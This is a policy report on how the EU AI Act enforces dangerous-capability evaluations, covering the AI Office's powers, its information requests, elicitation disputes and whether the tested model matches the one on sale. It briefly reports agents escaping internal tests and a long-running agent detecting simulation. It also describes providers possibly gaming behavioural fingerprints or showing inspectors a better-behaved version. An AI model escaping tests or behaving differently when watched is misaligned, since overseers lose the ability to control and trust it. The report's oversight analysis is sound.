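Even a perfect test can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make this point about the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. One of their examples is an app that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Its makers claimed 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

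Suppose 200 people in a group of 100,000 have melanoma, and a hospital can choose between three programs.

| Program | Melanomas missed | Healthy people referred to a doctor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no melanoma" | 200 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Refers few people | 40 | 998 | 99.0% |
| Refers many people | 10 | 4,990 | 95.0% |

The useless program has the highest accuracy. Of the other two, the one that refers more people finds 30 more melanomas but sends 3,992 more healthy people to a doctor, or about 133 for each extra melanoma. The choice between them depends on whether one considers a missed melanoma worse than 133 unnecessary referrals. More data would make the figures more precise, but people would still have to decide how to weigh a missed cancer against worry, cost and doctors' time.

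Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four such choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and where to set the limit. When choosing the data, developers have to decide which groups matter enough to be represented properly, although the choice can look purely technical. A test set may contain the right share of women and the right share of Black patients but very few Black women, so a program could perform poorly for Black women without anyone noticing. The Act helps by requiring developers to report accuracy for relevant groups.

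The right limit also depends on how people use the program. If it replaces check-ups by a dermatologist, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require it to do better than dermatologists. Lower performance might be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. They conclude that uniform thresholds can't work across all the uses the Act covers. They expect prEN 18229-2 to guide providers through the procedure but leave the difficult choices to providers and, ultimately, to enforcement agencies.

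Their argument rules out one accuracy figure for all high-risk systems, but not a figure for one well-defined use, such as screening the general population for melanoma. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that even task-specific standards will include such a figure, because standardisation bodies tend to avoid hard value judgements. This restraint is sensible, because committees of technical experts are well placed to describe how to count missed melanomas but have no special authority to decide how many are acceptable.

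The same applies to general-purpose models. A provider that sets its biological threshold at an uplift of 20 percentage points accepts more risk than one that chooses 10, perhaps in return for a model that is more useful to researchers. An expert committee could define how to measure the uplift, but a public authority should set the threshold and explain it, because the people who would bear the risk have no say in the provider's choice and very little in the committee's.

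### Would detailed rules freeze immature methods?

Companies often object that detailed rules lock in today's methods. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a statement on an early draft of the Code, criticises rules for "locking in rapidly evolving safety and security practices". Microsoft's German subsidiary filed the statement under its registration number in Germany's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025).

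Microsoft's best example was a proposal that providers commit a specific percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment. This would reward companies for using more staff time, even if a better automated tool could do the same work in less. The final Code omits the quota. Microsoft also objected to giving outside evaluators enough time, computing power and "non-restrictive" access on request, because industry norms were still developing. This objection is much weaker, because evaluators will need time and access whichever methods they use, and developers largely control the norms that Microsoft wanted the Code to wait for.

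Freezing a test in a standard can also benefit companies. If a harmonised standard named a test that later became too easy, providers that passed it could keep their presumption of conformity until the Commission withdrew or restricted the reference to the standard. The public would be relying on an obsolete test, and the AI Office would have to prove that the test had become inadequate. Companies that already did well on it would have little reason to ask for a new one.

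A standard can fix the evaluation procedure while letting the tests within it change, which is the best reply to the objection that standards freeze test methods. It could require evaluators to define the danger, show that the test relates to it, try hard to elicit the relevant ability from the model, report uncertainty and have independent experts check a sample of the questions. It could also say when evaluators must replace a test, for instance once three developers' models score above 90%. Evaluators could then swap one set of virology questions for another without revising the standard.

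Procedures can go out of date too, though more slowly. Guidance written for question benchmarks doesn't cover an agent that works for 40 hours and may detect that it is in a simulation. Paskov and colleagues therefore want standards that adapt to changes in technology and risk. A fixed review date would help, as would a rule letting evaluators use another method if they can show that it is at least as informative.

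The list of current tests needs a different legal status from the procedure. The Commission reviews a harmonised standard before giving it legal effect, so it would have good reason to reject one that referred to a list others could change afterwards. The procedure could go into the harmonised standard, and the AI Office or the proposed taskforce could keep the list as guidance. A provider that followed the procedure would then be presumed to have tested in the right way, but would still have to justify its choice of test.

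## How can a regulator enforce a duty to evaluate?

Without a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, the AI Office has to judge each provider's tests individually. It has had formal powers to act on its judgement since 2 August 2026. Providers' duty to evaluate began a year earlier, but in that first year the Office could only ask them to cooperate.

The Office still prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues, informal talks in which officials and providers discuss how to assess and reduce risks. The European Commission calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice". The Office may use its formal powers when they are not sufficient.

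### The AI Office's powers

The mildest power is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask for the documents that providers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines for a misleading answer. The provider must reply, and remains responsible for mistakes even if its lawyers wrote the reply. In a dispute about testing, the Commission could use this power to obtain the test harness, the logs and any results that the provider left out of its report.

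The AI Office can also test a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, on two grounds listed on the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It may check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the answers to its requests for information were insufficient. It may also investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel, without having to request information first.

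Article 92 mentions access through source code or an API (the interface other software uses to send questions to a model). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, specifies that the Commission may demand the model's parameters, access to the servers that run it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the Commission's testers do. On paper, this is more access than Anthropic and OpenAI have granted their embedded evaluators.

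Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that doesn't comply with these requests can face a fine. If the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

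Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but it doesn't mention Article 55. On this wording, the Commission can't clearly order a provider to repeat a poor evaluation. The omission may be a drafting mistake, but a provider's lawyers would notice it. The Commission could instead fine the provider for the poor evaluation, or run its own test and request safeguards if the result is bad.

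The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The €15 million figure sets the cap only when turnover is below €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that the same cap applies to breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information, ignoring a requested measure and refusing access to a model, so a provider that conceals a bad test result risks the same maximum fine as one that never ran the test.

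The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before opening proceedings, for example by keeping a model off the market. This requires a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

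The Office has few staff for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

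The 2025 laboratory trial of novices took four people more than a year, so the Office can't repeat every provider's most important study. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the Office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems right, although it means a smaller provider's bad test could go unnoticed for a long time.

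### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. He is a partner in a firm that represents providers, so he was well placed to know. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be the date of the first requests because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported them on 26 August.

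There is also some confusion about whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies may ignore a "simple" request about an AI system, but not one that the Office makes by formal decision. But Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction and requires the provider to reply. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't reply, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Article 101 doesn't require a second request, so sending one would be cautious.

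More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Many of the questions were about copyright and training data, and these went to companies that had not published the required summary of their data or had not answered informal enquiries. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these providers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

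The Commission did not at first name the companies that received its requests for information. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. By 9 November the companies had replied and the Office was analysing the answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

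Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. One likely reason is that the agents escaped during internal tests, while the Act mainly regulates models that providers place on the market.

Virkkunen also told ECO that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, but the Act lets a provider's own staff do the testing. The requirement for outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which Meta has not signed. The Office could ask Meta how it uses outside evaluators, but would find it much harder to fine the company for not using any.

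The AI Office has so far announced no fine or formal proceedings over these matters. It is preparing to rely less on companies' answers. etailment's *KI-Anbieter erhalten erste AI-Act-Anfragen* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

### ENISA's access to two models

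ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has begun testing two American models. The French technology site Clubic reports that ENISA gained access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after OpenAI released it on 3 September. ENISA had to wait until September for access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic first announced the model's hacking abilities.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because the week is counted from a release and the five months from an announcement. ENISA waited about five weeks for OpenAI if we count from the company's 7 August warning about Astra's cyber capabilities. Anthropic was still much slower. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access, and Anthropic agreed in principle in June but took about three more months to provide it.

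Article 55 only sets out what providers must do, although Clubic describes the tests as an application of it and says it empowers regulators to examine models directly. Article 92 gives the Commission the power to demand access, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August. Anthropic's agreement in June was therefore not a response to an enforceable demand, and both companies probably gave access voluntarily.

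Whether access is voluntary or compelled matters if a test goes badly for the company. A company that grants access voluntarily can limit what the testers may do or withdraw its permission. If the Commission demands access under Article 92, the company risks a fine for refusing, and the Commission can respond to a worrying result by requesting safeguards under Article 93.

### When the provider and the regulator get different results

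Suppose a provider promises extra safeguards for any model that can complete 50% of a set of 200 hacking tasks. It applies a safety margin of five points, so it treats 45% as reaching that level. In August, it reports that a new model scored 42% and releases it with ordinary safeguards. In October, the AI Office runs the same tasks on the model and gets 56%.

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the two results, because if they were independent, a gap this large would appear by chance only about once in 200 times. The Office could look for the cause by starting from the provider's own test and changing one condition at a time.

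| Model version | Harness | Budget per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in August | Provider's | 5 million tokens | 42% |
| On sale in October | Provider's | 5 million tokens | 43% |
| On sale in October | AI Office's | 5 million tokens | 49% |
| On sale in October | AI Office's | 50 million tokens | 56% |

In this example, the newer version accounts for one point of the gap, the harness for six and the budget for seven. The shares might differ if the Office made the changes in another order, since a larger budget may help more with a better harness. But most of the gap comes from how hard each side tried to elicit the model's abilities.

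Whether the model is dangerous now depends on what the version on sale can do with the harness and budget that a realistic attacker could use. If the Office's harness is free to download and tokens cost $10 per million, the larger budget is $500 per task, which a criminal group could easily afford. The 56% figure would then be the better guide. It would be less relevant if the harness depended on secret knowledge that no attacker in the risk scenario has.

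The provider could object that the Office tried many harnesses and reported the one with the highest score. That objection is fair unless the Office chose its harness using a separate set of tasks.

The margin can decide the case. The 95% interval around the Office's score runs from about 49% to 63%, so the Office can't quite exclude a true rate below 50%, but it can exclude one below 45%, the level at which the provider had promised to act. The dispute also suggests that a five-point margin was too small, since the harness and budget alone moved the score by 13 points.

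Whether the provider broke the law in August is a separate question. The "state of the art" in Article 55 presumably means the state of the art in August, since it would be unreasonable to judge a test by methods that nobody had yet. The provider would have to produce records from August showing which methods it considered and why it stopped trying to raise the score. A signatory of the Code couldn't defend itself by pointing to competitors' tests, but a company that hasn't signed might try that defence.

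To justify a fine, the Office would have to show that a better method was available in August and that the provider was at least negligent in not using it. If somebody published the harness in September, a fine for using the older one would be hard to defend. But any competent tester could have set a larger token budget in August, so the Office could ask why the provider stopped at five million tokens if the score was still rising.

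To request safeguards, the Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern about the risk, but it doesn't need to prove fault. It could therefore lose the argument about the August test and still require the provider to protect the public from the risk found in the October test. This is sensible because a model is no less dangerous if its developer made an honest mistake.

Before imposing any fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. The response can be no longer than 50 pages, excluding supporting evidence. The Code treats 20 business days, or about four weeks, as adequate for most evaluations, so a provider that wanted to repeat the test properly might need an extension, which the Commission can grant.

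The provider may also see the evidence against it, including the test questions if they are in the file. Outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read unredacted documents on its behalf, but the provider's employees can't. This partly protects a secret test, because the experts can look for faulty questions without showing them to the people who train the model.

### Was the tested model the one people use?

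In the example, the new version changed the score by only one point, but it could have changed it by 15. Without a record of the versions, neither side would know whether they had tested the same thing.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, explain why a model's name doesn't identify exactly which system was tested. When a customer sends a request to a named model, the company answers it with the parameters, hidden instructions, filters, search tools and software it is using at that moment. It can change any of these without changing the name. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

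The paper defines the problem formally. Let *i* be the model's name and *c* the context of use, such as the date, the country or the type of account. The configuration the user reaches is *r*(*i*; *c*). A safety claim about *i* is sound for a set of contexts only if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same in all of them. For example, a test in August supports a claim about October only if the name still leads to the same configuration.

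Ristea and Mavroudis checked this with a code that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers to identify the configuration. They collected 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. None of the names met their standard for stability, including those with a fixed date, which customers use because they want a version that doesn't change. However, the code doesn't show whether a change affected the model's behaviour, and some changes may have been as harmless as replacing a server.

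A safety test can't always use the exact product that customers get, because testers also need the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider therefore has to show that both versions have the same parameters, apart from any changes it made for the test, and that it tested the safeguards as released. It should also disclose any training it did after the main tests.

A hash, a short code calculated from a file, would help with the parameters because in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The provider could put the hash in its report, and the AI Office could compare it with the hash of the file on the servers that customers use. Ristea and Mavroudis also propose cryptographic attestation, in which the provider's infrastructure produces verifiable evidence of what it is running. This needs the provider's cooperation, but the Commission can demand access to the infrastructure.

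Their other proposal is behavioural fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions over time. An outsider can do this without the provider's help. But it only detects changes that affect those answers, and a provider that knew the questions could train a new version to answer them as the old one did. The AI Office could reduce this risk by sending questions unannounced from ordinary customer accounts. Otherwise, a provider could in principle give inspectors a better-behaved version than it gives everyone else.

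A provider could keep a log of all changes and repeat a short test when it alters the parameters, tools or safeguards. If the short test showed a noticeable difference, the provider would have to repeat the full evaluation. Requiring a full evaluation after every change would be excessive and would discourage providers from fixing safety problems quickly.

### Three ways to enforce safety

In the EU, the AI Office must judge whether a test was good enough. California mainly requires a developer to be honest about its published safety policy and to follow it. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let a court halt a model when a danger is imminent. Each approach requires different evidence from evaluations.

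| What the authority enforces | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Good tests (EU) | The full test record, access to the model and often a second test | Experts disagree about the state of the art, or the authority lacks the staff to check |
| Honesty about a published policy (California) | The policy in force at the time, dated test records and what the company told the public | A company keeps a weak promise |
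| A halt in an emergency (Anthropic draft) | A quick demonstration that the model on sale can cause serious harm, and that its safeguards won't prevent it | The evidence arrives too late, or a court halts a harmless model |

In California, by contrast, the provider in the hacking test dispute would probably have done nothing wrong if it had published its harness and budget, run the test as promised and truthfully reported 42%. Even if the state learned that the method was weak, it couldn't punish the provider for using it. But if the provider's staff had also measured 56% and its public summary left this out, officials could pursue it for a misleading statement without deciding which harness was better.

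This kind of case depends more on documents and employees than on technical experts, so a small agency can handle it. But such cases can't improve a policy with few or weak commitments. Ziosi and colleagues write that the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

A court order would require stronger evidence about the danger itself. A score of 56% shows that the model can complete many hacking tasks in a test, but a judge would also want to know whether an attacker could get the same help from the released product and whether serious harm was likely to follow soon. Evaluations are poor evidence that harm is likely soon, because they test abilities and seldom reveal anyone's plans. Evidence of an attack already under way would be more persuasive, but by then an order might only limit the damage. An order could do very little about a model whose parameters people have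 already downloaded.

The EU's emergency power has a different weakness. The Commission can keep a model off the market without going to court first, but only if there are signs of an infringement as well as a risk of serious damage. If a provider has tested its model carefully, reported everything and still released something dangerous, there may be no infringement. The Commission would then have to use Article 93, which doesn't require one.

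When a developer warns that its own system is dangerous, these authorities should ask whether the safeguards are adequate for the danger the developer reports. Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That sounds reasonable, but if regulators treated every such warning as grounds for a ban, developers would have a strong reason to stop looking for dangers or to describe them more mildly.

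The EU also has an honesty rule. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. The AI Office has 38 people working on AI safety, so it will probably find it easier to prove that a company left out a result than that its evaluation harness fell short of the state of the art. Its first successful case about evaluations may therefore, like a Californian one, concern what a company reported rather than how well it tested its model.
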